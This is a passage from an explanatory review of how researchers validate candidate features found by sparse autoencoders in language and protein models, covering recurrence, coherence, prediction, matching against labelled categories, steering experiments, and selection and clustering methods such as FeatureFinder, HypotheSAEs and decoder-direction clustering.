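# Validating candidate features found by sparse autoencoders against labelled reference categories

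## What is a candidate feature, and what would validating it have to show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts that a person can understand. The parts come without names, so someone looks at the inputs that activate a part, notices what they seem to have in common, and proposes that the part stands for it. For example, a part might stand for French text, or for the places where a protein holds a zinc ion. It is harder to check whether the proposal is right. Much of the work on this question concerns protein models, because biologists had already labelled proteins in great detail for other purposes.

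### Activations, latents and the SAE

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, turns every token into a list of numbers, the token's activations. Protein language models do the same with proteins, using residues, the amino acids in a protein's chain, as tokens. These models learn by predicting residues hidden during training. The smallest version of ESM-2, a widely studied protein language model, has 320 activations per residue at each layer.

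Most of those 320 numbers, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point. On this account, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A space of many dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than there are neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

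Researchers use an SAE to undo this mixing. Write the activations of one token as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $D$ numbers. The SAE has $F$ hidden units, with $F$ usually several times larger than $D$, and these units are its latents. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, an encoder first computes how active each latent $i$ is:

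$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A latent "fires" on a token when $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ exceeds zero, or exceeds some higher threshold that the researcher picks. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

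The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which is what that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ when it fires, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant vector, also learned. Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}(R + \lambda S), \qquad R = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2, \qquad S = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\|$$

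The mean is over the training tokens. $R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. $S$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is the length of the decoder direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty while keeping the reconstruction the same, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate.

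A common alternative drops the penalty and uses a TopK rule, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in the SAE primer in *Position*. The encoder keeps the $K$ largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. Researchers choose $K$ and the number of latents before training, and their choices vary a good deal. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied TopK to a model that sorts news articles by topic. They used 768 activations per token, 6,144 latents and $K = 8$, so at most one latent in 768 can be active on a token. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAEs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In those SAEs, 256 of 2,048 latents,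 or one in eight, can be active on a residue.

### Why training yields candidates and no findings

Many papers call these hidden units "features", but "latent" is the safer word because it leaves open whether the unit corresponds to anything. The loss combines the error in reconstructing the activations with a penalty on latent activity. It uses no labels, and neither term measures whether a latent is meaningful.

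There is still reason to expect latents to be meaningful. Peng and colleagues' intuition is that a corpus spans a huge number of concepts while any one sentence contains only a few, so a code that rebuilds each sentence from a few active parts may well settle on parts that resemble concepts. In practice, the parts often do resemble concepts. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2 and found up to 2,548 latents per layer that clearly matched a known biological category, compared with at most 46 single neurons. Part of that gap arises because a layer has 10,240 latents and only 320 neurons; as shares, the best figures are about 25 per cent and 14 per cent. The latents also matched 143 different categories and the neurons only 15, which is a more telling comparison.

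In the same study, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys what the model had learned, and trained SAEs on the shuffled model. No latent matched any of the more complex biological categories, so the matches found with the original weights do depend on what ESM-2 learned. But hundreds of latents still matched individual amino acids strongly. Some latents that match a category well therefore come from the statistics of the input and would appear even if the model had learned nothing.

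Some latents have no single, clear meaning. Kerrigan and colleagues describe poor latents as ones that fire on several distinct concepts or show no clear pattern. Others may not fire at all. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, which had about 34 million latents, roughly 65 per cent never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. A researcher cannot identify which latents have these problems from a low loss. Templeton and colleagues call the loss only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

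A candidate feature is a latent, or a cluster of latents or of inputs, that someone has proposed as an interpretable feature but nobody has yet validated. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This is a demanding standard because a latent's inactivity must also indicate that the concept is absent. People usually look first at the inputs on which a latent fires most strongly, but these cannot show how often the concept occurs when the latent is inactive.

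### Where the labels come from

To compare a candidate with something outside the SAE, a researcher needs a reference category, a set of inputs or tokens labelled independently of the SAE, such as "zinc-binding site" or "French text". Labels come from different sources and are prone to different errors.

Some reference labels are curated by people. The curators of Swiss-Prot, the human-reviewed part of the protein database UniProt, record the functions of particular stretches of a protein. Simon and Zou converted these records for 50,000 proteins into yes-or-no labels on every residue, covering 433 categories. A missing label in curated data is ambiguous, because a residue without the label "zinc-binding" may not bind zinc, or nobody may have recorded that it does.

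Labels computed by rule have no such blanks. The program DSSP takes a three-dimensional structure and assigns every residue to a helix, a strand or a coil. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect helices from Boltz-1's activations and scored them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. F1 was 0.85 against DSSP labels and 0.41 against Swiss-Prot. Of the residues that counted as false alarms against Swiss-Prot, 90 per cent were helices according to DSSP. But DSSP labels are only as independent of the model as the structures they are computed from. Jedryszek and Crook ran DSSP on structures that Boltz-1 itself had predicted, and they concede that these labels are not fully external to the model.

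Finally, a language model can write the labels for any concept that someone can put into words. This method dominates for ordinary text because ordinary text has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues outline, one prompt produces a description from texts on which the latent fires, and a second has a language model mark which texts contain that concept. The researcher then compares the marks with the latent's activations. If the labeller is not shown the activations, its marks are independent of the SAE, but the choice of category still depends on the SAE because the description came from the latent. A good score therefore shows that words can capture the latent, which is a weaker result than agreement with a category that biologists defined for other reasons.

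### Five claims about one latent

Suppose someone proposes that a latent in a protein model detects zinc-binding residues, many of which are cysteines or histidines. This proposal involves several claims that need different evidence. Jedryszek and Crook separate whether a latent is coherent, whether anyone can describe it and whether the description has predictive power, and complain that researchers routinely conflate the three. The following list adds repeatability, agreement with known categories and the model's own use of the latent.

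| Claim | Observation that would support it for the zinc latent |
|---|---|
| Recurrence: the candidate comes back when someone repeats the analysis | SAEs trained from other random starting points, or on redrawn data, contain a latent with nearly the same decoder direction |
| Coherence: its activating examples share a pattern | A judge sees four stretches of protein where the latent fires and one intruder, and picks out the intruder more often than chance allows |
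| Prediction: a description of the pattern predicts new activations | Someone who has only the words "fires on zinc-binding residues" forecasts where the latent will fire, and where it will not, in unseen proteins |
| Match: the pattern coincides with a known category | The latent fires on annotated zinc-binding residues far more often than on other cysteines and histidines |
| Use: the model relies on the latent in its computation | Raising or removing the latent's activation while the model runs changes the outputs that involve zinc binding |

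Jedryszek and Crook found four latents in Boltz-1 that match zinc annotations well. The cysteines and histidines on which these latents fire are 6 to 13 times as likely to carry a zinc annotation as other cysteines and histidines. But the latents recur poorly in SAEs trained from other random seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a latent's decoder direction reappears, none of the four scores above 0.41, so the study's cutoff of 0.5 would have excluded them all. Three of the four passed the odd-one-out test for coherence. The fourth, latent 329, scored 0.42, which is above the 0.20 expected from guessing but below the pass mark of 0.5, so whether it counts as coherent depends on the threshold used.

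Another latent in the same SAE, number 796, has the opposite profile. It fires only on cysteine, clears the recurrence cutoff, and passes the odd-one-out test. Someone might mistake it for a zinc detector, perhaps because a few of its strongest examples happened to be zinc sites. Neither result would reveal the mistake, because both tests check only whether the latent has a stable pattern, and firing on cysteine is a stable pattern.

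Prediction and match can also differ, though they look more closely related. Jedryszek and Crook describe a latent that fires on the histidine of the "HRD" motif, a run of three residues found in enzymes called kinases. Among histidines, those on which it fires are 114 times as likely as average to belong to the motif, which is a very strong match. Yet it fires on only nine of the 23 such motifs in their data, so a person forecasting from the description "fires on HRD histidines" would have been wrong about the other 14. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, give a general reason to expect this. A protein model learns to predict hidden residues, and the distinctions that help with that task may be finer or coarser than the ones curators drew.

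A description can also predict a latent's activation when the latent matches no reference category. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write descriptions of 1,200 latents and then predict how strongly each would activate on held-out proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11). However, the predictions were for whole proteins, and the model also saw database information about each one, so 0.72 probably overstates how well the descriptions alone predict activation.

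Of the five claims, use is the one least supported by the other four. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, took the latent that best detects zinc fingers in an SAE on ESM-2, with an F1 of 0.907, and forced it to a high value while the model generated new sequences. They generated 100 sequences at each of eight strengths. The sequences became richer in histidine, but none contained a complete zinc finger. Their explanation is that raising one latent changes which amino acids appear without arranging them at the right distances from one another. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, likewise report that a high correlation between a latent and a concept does not guarantee control over what an antibody model generates.

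A failed intervention is hard to interpret. Jedryszek and colleagues found a direction in Boltz-1 that identifies strand residues well (F1 0.78), but adding it at any of thirteen layers did not measurably increase strands. They suspect that Boltz-1 represents strand pairing in a second set of activations, for pairs of residues, that they did not edit. They also distinguish adding a direction, which tests whether it is enough to change the output, from removing it, which tests whether the output depends on it. Adding their helix direction produced more helix, but removing it left the amount of helix almost unchanged, possibly because other directions carry the same information.

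Successful interventions also need careful interpretation. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini increased the activation of one zinc-finger latent in ESM-2 and got 3 zinc-finger matches in 180 generated sequences. Increasing two together gave 24, while the unaltered model and randomly chosen latents gave none. This is decent evidence that the latents influence the output, but the procedure multiplied a latent's activation by as much as 30 and added as much as 200 to it. ESM-2's response to such a large change is weak evidence about whether it uses the same latents when it processes an ordinary protein.

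## How are single latents chosen as candidates?

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that an SAE can have millions of latents, far too many for people to interpret one at a time. Researchers may choose candidates by browsing the latents and describing what they find, or by looking for latents that respond differently to different groups of inputs or predict an outcome, such as which headline gets more clicks. The evidence used to choose a latent cannot also be used to test it. For example, if a latent became a candidate because it fires more on a set of French texts, testing it requires other data.

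### Browsing

To browse, a researcher runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text and records when each latent fires. They discard latents that never fire, sort the rest by how often or how strongly they fire, and collect example texts for each. A language model then reads the examples and describes what they have in common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this practice to work in 2023 that used GPT-4 to describe ordinary neurons. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for this, put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

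A latent's description depends on which examples the language model is given. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, compared two ways of choosing them for 100 latents of an SAE trained on restaurant reviews. One used the texts that activated the latent most strongly, alongside random texts. The other used texts from the top and bottom tenths of the latent's activations. Using the strongest activations led to narrower descriptions. Texts that fit these descriptions were more likely to activate the latent, but the descriptions missed more of the texts that activate it. For instance, a latent that activates on articles about European leaders might be described as "articles about Napoleon".

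Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead draw examples from the latent's whole activation range. They bin documents by the latent's highest activation in each, add a bin of documents on which it does not fire, and sample from every bin. The language model sees a short snippet around each document's most active token and writes at most 20 words.

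A description can also miss the main point. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, give the example of a latent in Google's language model Gemma 2. A language model described it as firing on expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, without mentioning that the texts were in informal French. Their program revises such descriptions up to four times. With the two stronger language models they tried, a revised version scored best for about 80 per cent of latents. But a random choice among one original and four revisions would also pick a revision 80 per cent of the time. With the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, the original won for 37 per cent of latents, more than the 20 per cent expected by chance. These win rates are no evidence that revising helps on average, though it did help with the French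 latent.

Browsing assumes that a latent has a pattern worth describing. A language model asked what ten texts have in common will nearly always give an answer, so a description is weak evidence of such a pattern. The choice of texts also limits what browsing can find. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, argue that searches driven by frequency find common patterns and miss rarer ones, such as a latent for a literary technique. One of their alternatives uses no texts. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into words, list the 25 words that the latent most promotes, and keep the latents whose words fit a target emotion. This takes seconds for 131,072 latents, but the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for.

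### Contrast between groups

A researcher who already has groups of inputs, such as prompts in different languages, can search for latents that distinguish the groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando automate this search with a program called FeatureFinder, which they ran mainly on SAEs for Gemma 2.

1. Run every prompt through the model and the SAE, and reduce each latent's activations to one number per prompt, for example the mean over tokens. The result is a matrix with a row for each prompt and a column for each latent.
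2. Normalise each row and take logarithms, because most entries are zero and a few are very large.
3. Compress the rows with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the prompts vary most. FeatureFinder computes up to 200 of these and uses at most 50 in the next step.
4. Link each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours in the compressed space.
5. Split the resulting graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for sets of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest.
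6. For each group and each latent, apply a rank-sum test. This ranks all the prompts by the latent's activation and asks whether the group's prompts sit higher in the ranking than chance would put them. A correction allows for the number of latents tested.
7. Discard latents whose difference is reliable but small, and rank the rest by how strongly and specifically they separate the group.

The last step matters because with hundreds of prompts per group even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The main measure of size is Cohen's $d$:

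$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{group}} - \bar{a}_{\text{rest}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the latent's mean activation and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. FeatureFinder requires $d > 0.3$ (still a modest difference), a corrected p-value below 0.001, and minimum values for two other measures.

To check the clustering, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando generated 500 prompts in each of 20 languages and compared the clusters with the language labels. They scored agreement with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on how often the clusters and the labels both group a pair of prompts together or both separate them. ARI is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Normalised mutual information (NMI), which also has a maximum of 1, measures how much a prompt's cluster reveals about its language. The silhouette score uses no labels and is high when prompts lie closer to their own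 cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

| Method | ARI | NMI | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph with Leiden | 0.315 | 0.536 | 0.005 |
| Agglomerative clustering (merges the closest clusters step by step) | 0.130 | 0.304 | 0.078 |
| K-means (assigns each prompt to the nearest of a fixed number of centres) | 0.118 | 0.278 | 0.112 |
| Random assignment | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.042 |

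The neighbour graph recovers languages much better than the alternatives, though its ARI of 0.315 is far from perfect. Someone without labels who relied on the silhouette score would have chosen k-means, the one of the three real methods that agrees least with the labels.

The result may also be fragile. In a second experiment, with 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the same default settings produced 271 clusters and an ARI of 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried 18 settings, and none exceeded 0.031. They attribute the drop to the smaller amount of data. They may be right, but they did not rerun k-means on the smaller set, so we can't tell whether the neighbour graph still did better. NMI also fell, to 0.167. It would have stayed fairly high if each language had only split into several clusters, so many clusters must have mixed languages.

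It is also unclear how much the clusters affect the choice of latents. In the main description of the method, the rank-sum test compares prompts that carry a label with prompts that do not, so the clustering would not affect the choice. In the appendix, the test is instead run on each cluster. If so, the chosen latents mark clusters that only partly match languages, and the p-values are too small because the same activations are used both to form the clusters and to test for differences between them.

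Every version of the statistical filters left Marin-Llobet and Ferrando with far more latents than they were willing to keep. They grouped languages into five families and had a language model screen the candidates for specificity and relevance.

| Language family | Candidates after the statistical filters | Kept after screening | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 | 0.7% |
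| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Germanic | 753 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 | 1.4% |

Only 69 of 8,353 candidates survived, so in practice the language model did most of the selecting. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando intended the early steps to be permissive. They give no error rate for the screening, so the number of good candidates it rejected is unknown.

They then compared the remaining latents' activations on prompts from their own category with their activations on random control prompts. The markers for all five families fired more on their own category, as did markers for computer code, mathematics and harmful content ($p < 10^{-4}$). They do not say whether the test prompts were held out from the search. The test used 500 prompts per language, which is also FeatureFinder's default for the search. If the test reused the search prompts, the markers were almost certain to pass, because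 they had been selected for firing more on those prompts. If the prompts were new, the result shows that the difference holds on more prompts of the same kind, but not that the latents respond to language, because prompts in two languages may also differ in topic or punctuation.

This follows from what the route assumes. Although the paper speaks of finding markers without supervision, its authors list the need for prompts with group labels among its limitations. The labels define what counts as a discovery, and a latent that responds equally to all the groups cannot become a candidate. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran into this when they applied FeatureFinder to the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Earlier researchers had found by hand four neurons that help the model close quotation marks. FeatureFinder recovered two of them, which is good independent support for the method.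 It missed a third because that neuron fires on both single and double quotes, and the prompts were grouped by type of quote. (The fourth works on a quantity that the program did not measure.)

Matching the groups of texts more closely reduces the risk of selecting latents that respond to the wrong difference. Presa and Oliveira wrote 24 pairs of passages by hand. The passages in each pair have the same content, but only one uses a literary technique, and neither contains words for emotions. However, the sample is small and reflects its writers' idea of the technique. For other questions, the groups already exist. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* groups texts by the language model that wrote them, and reports that Grok 4 is more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions.

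### Predicting an outcome

Movva and colleagues start from texts that each come with an outcome, and look for concepts that predict it. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on text embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one list of numbers (1,536 in their case), so each latent has one activation per text. They then choose latents with a lasso, a regression that sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero. For a numerical outcome it minimises

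$$\frac{1}{N}\|\mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol{\beta}\|^2 + \lambda\left(|\beta_1| + |\beta_2| + \dots + |\beta_M|\right)$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ the activations of the $M$ latents, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ the coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents with a nonzero coefficient, and Movva and colleagues adjust it until exactly 20 remain. GPT-4o writes three descriptions of each, and they keep the one that best separates texts with high activations from texts with low ones.

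The final step tests the descriptions on held-out texts. GPT-4o mini marks which descriptions apply to each text, without using the SAE. A regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of marks, and a description passes if its coefficient is significant after correction for 20 tests. Some headlines appeared in several experiments, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline was in both the training and the held-out data.

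They applied the method to pairs of headlines labelled by which got more clicks, restaurant reviews labelled by star rating, and speeches in the US Congress labelled by the speaker's party. They compared it with three other methods. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units, BERTopic sorts texts into topics, and HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from examples. The table gives the number of descriptions, out of 20, that passed.

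| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Cost limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 training texts for reviews and speeches, while HypotheSAEs used many more. The headlines are the fairest comparison because every method could use all of them, and the gap between HypotheSAEs and the other two methods is widest there. Headlines got more clicks when they mentioned surprise or shock and fewer when they asked the reader a question.

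Movva and colleagues also tested the method on a case with known answers. The outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics assigned by its editors, and the method had to identify those topics. It found two, episodes of *The Simpsons* and Atlantic tropical cyclones. Its descriptions of the other three were related but too broad or too narrow, such as "a New York State Route" for roads across the north-eastern United States.

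The lasso selects a latent, but the held-out test judges its description, so a good latent with a poor description can fail. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the description can lose. Let $Z$ now be 1 when a single latent fires and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when its description applies, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. They measure predictiveness by the difference in average outcome, $S(Z) = |\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]|$, and show that

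$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent pick out the same texts. If both are 0.8, and the latent and the concept are each absent from 90 per cent of texts, the limit is about 0.22. All but one of the significant headline descriptions have a difference of 0.16 or less. The theorem gives no guarantee for effects of that size, so the held-out test is essential. The wording of a description also matters in practice. For one latent in the reviews, "disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, while a vaguer description about managers responding to complaints explained 0.3 per cent.

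The held-out test uses new texts, so it repeats less of the selection than FeatureFinder's test may. But it rests on the same assumption that whatever predicts the outcome is of interest. In the speeches, one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority in that Congress, and the majority manages the Senate's business, so the phrase probably reflects who was in charge much more than how Republicans speak. Held-out speeches from the same Congress cannot reveal this, because Republicans held the majority in those too.

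Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, tested such a search on two collections of bills that they built to differ in several known ways. They wanted to recover only the differences within social policy. When they made the relevant bills scarce, the lasso recovered those differences no better than a random choice of latents (F1 of 0.23 for both). Their own method, which compares bills only with others on the same topic and gives rare topics more weight, raised F1 to 0.53, but it requires the researcher to specify which topics matter.

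Dugan and colleagues instead describe all the latents first, keep those whose descriptions predict their activations well, and only then fit a lasso-type classifier to tell AI-written text from human writing. On one test set, this filter left F1 at 92 per cent for SAEs tuned on similar text, but lowered it from 89 to 81 per cent for untuned SAEs. Some of the untuned SAEs' information about AI writing was evidently in latents that the language model could not describe well. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE already trained on a separate body of text, so that the latents are fixed before the analysis begins, and then tests large numbers of them together.

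## How does clustering produce candidates?

A large SAE often splits one broad concept among many narrow latents, so a single latent may capture only part of it. Researchers therefore also cluster latents and propose a whole cluster as a candidate. Others cluster inputs and propose that the inputs in a cluster share a concept. A cluster's meaning depends on what the researchers group and how they define similarity.

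| What the researcher clusters | When two items count as similar | What a cluster contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | They point nearly the same way, or lie in the same plane or other small subspace | Latents that add similar things to the reconstruction |
| Firing patterns | They fire on the same documents | Latents that occur together |
| Descriptions | A language model judges them to be alike | Latents that sound alike |
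| Inputs | The same latents fire on them | Texts, sentences or scenes |

Grouping latents by decoder direction can produce different clusters from grouping them by which latents fire together. A latent for "Monday" and one for "Tuesday" may have similar decoder directions but never fire on the same word. A latent for olive oil and one for oven temperatures may fire in the same recipes even though their directions are dissimilar.

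### Decoder directions

Decoder directions are fixed once training ends, so a researcher can cluster them without running any text through the model. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, Team Steer applied this to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, and to a small version of Gemma 2. HDBSCAN finds dense regions. Roughly, it joins latents that lie very close together, gradually relaxes how close they have to be, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of distances. It leaves latents outside any dense region unassigned, as "noise". HDBSCAN assigned less than 10 per cent of latents to clusters in every layer of Gemma 2, and about 35 per cent in the best layer of GPT-2 Small.

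The team then drew the clusters with UMAP, which flattens points from many dimensions into a two-dimensional map and is designed to keep near neighbours together. Because the clustering came first, UMAP's settings affected only the map. Other researchers run UMAP first and apply HDBSCAN to the result, so settings such as how many neighbours of each point to preserve also affect the clusters.

Some of the clusters are easy to interpret. One contains 17 latents for compass directions, and another contains latents for the days of the week plus one for "yesterday". But the compass cluster comes from an SAE applied to GPT-2's activations before the first layer. Its latents can depend only on a token and its position, so the cluster cannot reflect anything GPT-2 computed from context. Another cluster contains five latents that fire on the word "side" in different senses, and another contains latents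 for all kinds of "points", including percentage points and points in a game. Latents may therefore have similar directions because they fire on the same word, even when its meaning differs.

Interpreting a cluster as a whole can reveal what its latents share, but it can also hide latents that don't belong. In one cluster of 11 latents about cooking, a language model described two as firing on punctuation or special characters. They may fire on punctuation in recipes, in which case the cluster reveals a connection that the separate descriptions missed. Or they may not belong, and the group's description leaves them out because the other nine outnumber them. The group's description fits both cases, but looking at where the two latents fire would settle the question.

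Cosine similarity also misses some relationships, because two perpendicular directions have a similarity of zero even though both may be needed to describe a position on the same plane. Levinson therefore used k-subspace clustering on 16,384 latents from a larger Gemma 2 model in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). This resembles k-means, but each cluster has a line, plane or larger subspace instead of a centre. The algorithm assigns every latent to the subspace nearest its decoder direction, refits the subspaces, and repeats. Levinson used the clusters to look for latents that jointly represent the model's uncertainty among several possibilities.

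*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument for clustering decoder directions. The researchers were looking for features that need more than one dimension. Days of the week are an example, because placing seven days in order around a circle takes two coordinates. The researchers call such a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

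An SAE could represent the whole circle with two latents, but the sparsity penalty discourages this because both would have to be active for most days. Training is more likely to produce many latents spread around the circle, with one or a few active at a time. Neighbouring latents will have similar directions, so clustering should bring them back together. The procedure has three steps.

1. Cluster the decoder directions.
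2. For each cluster, rebuild the model's activations using only the latents in that cluster.
3. Project the rebuilt activations onto their main directions of variation, and look for shapes such as circles.

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering, which turns the similarities into a graph and divides it into a chosen number of parts with weak connections between them. They grouped about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500. The three that stood out represented days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in a circle. They also automatically scored how well the clusters met the definition of irreducibility, and the weekday cluster ranked ninth.

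Spectral clustering was difficult to run on the 65,536 latents of an SAE for Mistral 7B, a larger model, so the researchers instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated every connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, each containing 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found features for days of the week and months of the year, but no other obviously interesting, clearly irreducible feature.

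A connected set can include latents that are quite unlike each other if a chain of similar latents connects them. This helps keep a circle together, since latents on opposite sides don't have to be similar. But it also means that a low similarity cutoff can merge all the latents into one cluster. When Engels and colleagues varied the cutoff, the weekday cluster remained across a reasonably wide range. It disappeared at low values, where all the latents merged, and at high values, where each latent was in its own cluster.

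The number of latents in such a cluster is a poor estimate of how many dimensions the feature has. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered the decoder directions of GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs. For each cluster of more than three latents, it counted the dimensions needed to capture 80 per cent of the variation. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral.

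A cluster's shape can also mislead. A circle of weekdays suggests that points between Tuesday and Wednesday mean something, perhaps a time of day, and Engels and colleagues reported some evidence for this in Mistral. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on a weekday circle that they built from average activations in Llama 3.1. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but clock times moved the activations by at most about 6 degrees, roughly as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". Pushing the activations around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The days lie in a circle, but the model seems to treat them as seven separate states. "Day of the week" is therefore a well-supported candidate, but "time within the week" is not.

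### Firing patterns

A second approach groups latents that fire together, ignoring their directions. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used it to study what a model would learn from preference data, in which each prompt has two responses and a mark showing which is better. They grouped latents because single ones were too narrow to describe whole behaviours. Their SAE had about 65,000 latents.

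1. Record whether each latent fired at all on each text sample.
2. Compute the normalised mutual information (NMI) between every pair of latents.
3. Link the top 1 per cent of pairs, and weight each link by its NMI.
4. Split the resulting graph with the Leiden algorithm, which FeatureFinder also uses.
5. Drop clusters with fewer than four latents. This left 814.

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether one latent fired tells us about whether the other did. For latents $g$ and $h$, let $p(a,b)$ be the share of samples in which $g$ is in state $a$ and $h$ is in state $b$, with 1 for firing and 0 for not firing. Then

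$$I(g,h) = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}, \qquad \mathrm{NMI}(g,h) = \frac{I(g,h)}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

where $H_g$ is the entropy of latent $g$, which measures how uncertain its state is. If $g$ fires on a share $q$ of samples, $H_g = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$.

Suppose two latents each fire on 100 of 1,000 documents, and both fire on 80 of them. Each then fires without the other on 20 documents, and neither fires on the remaining 880. If they were independent, they would fire together on only 10 documents. The mutual information is

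$$0.08\log_2\frac{0.08}{0.01} + 2 \times 0.02\log_2\frac{0.02}{0.09} + 0.88\log_2\frac{0.88}{0.81} \approx 0.258$$

Each latent has an entropy of about 0.469, so the NMI is 0.258 / 0.469, or about 0.55. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of latents.

| Documents where $g$ fires | Documents where $h$ fires | Documents where both fire | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 0.55 |
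| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 1.00 |

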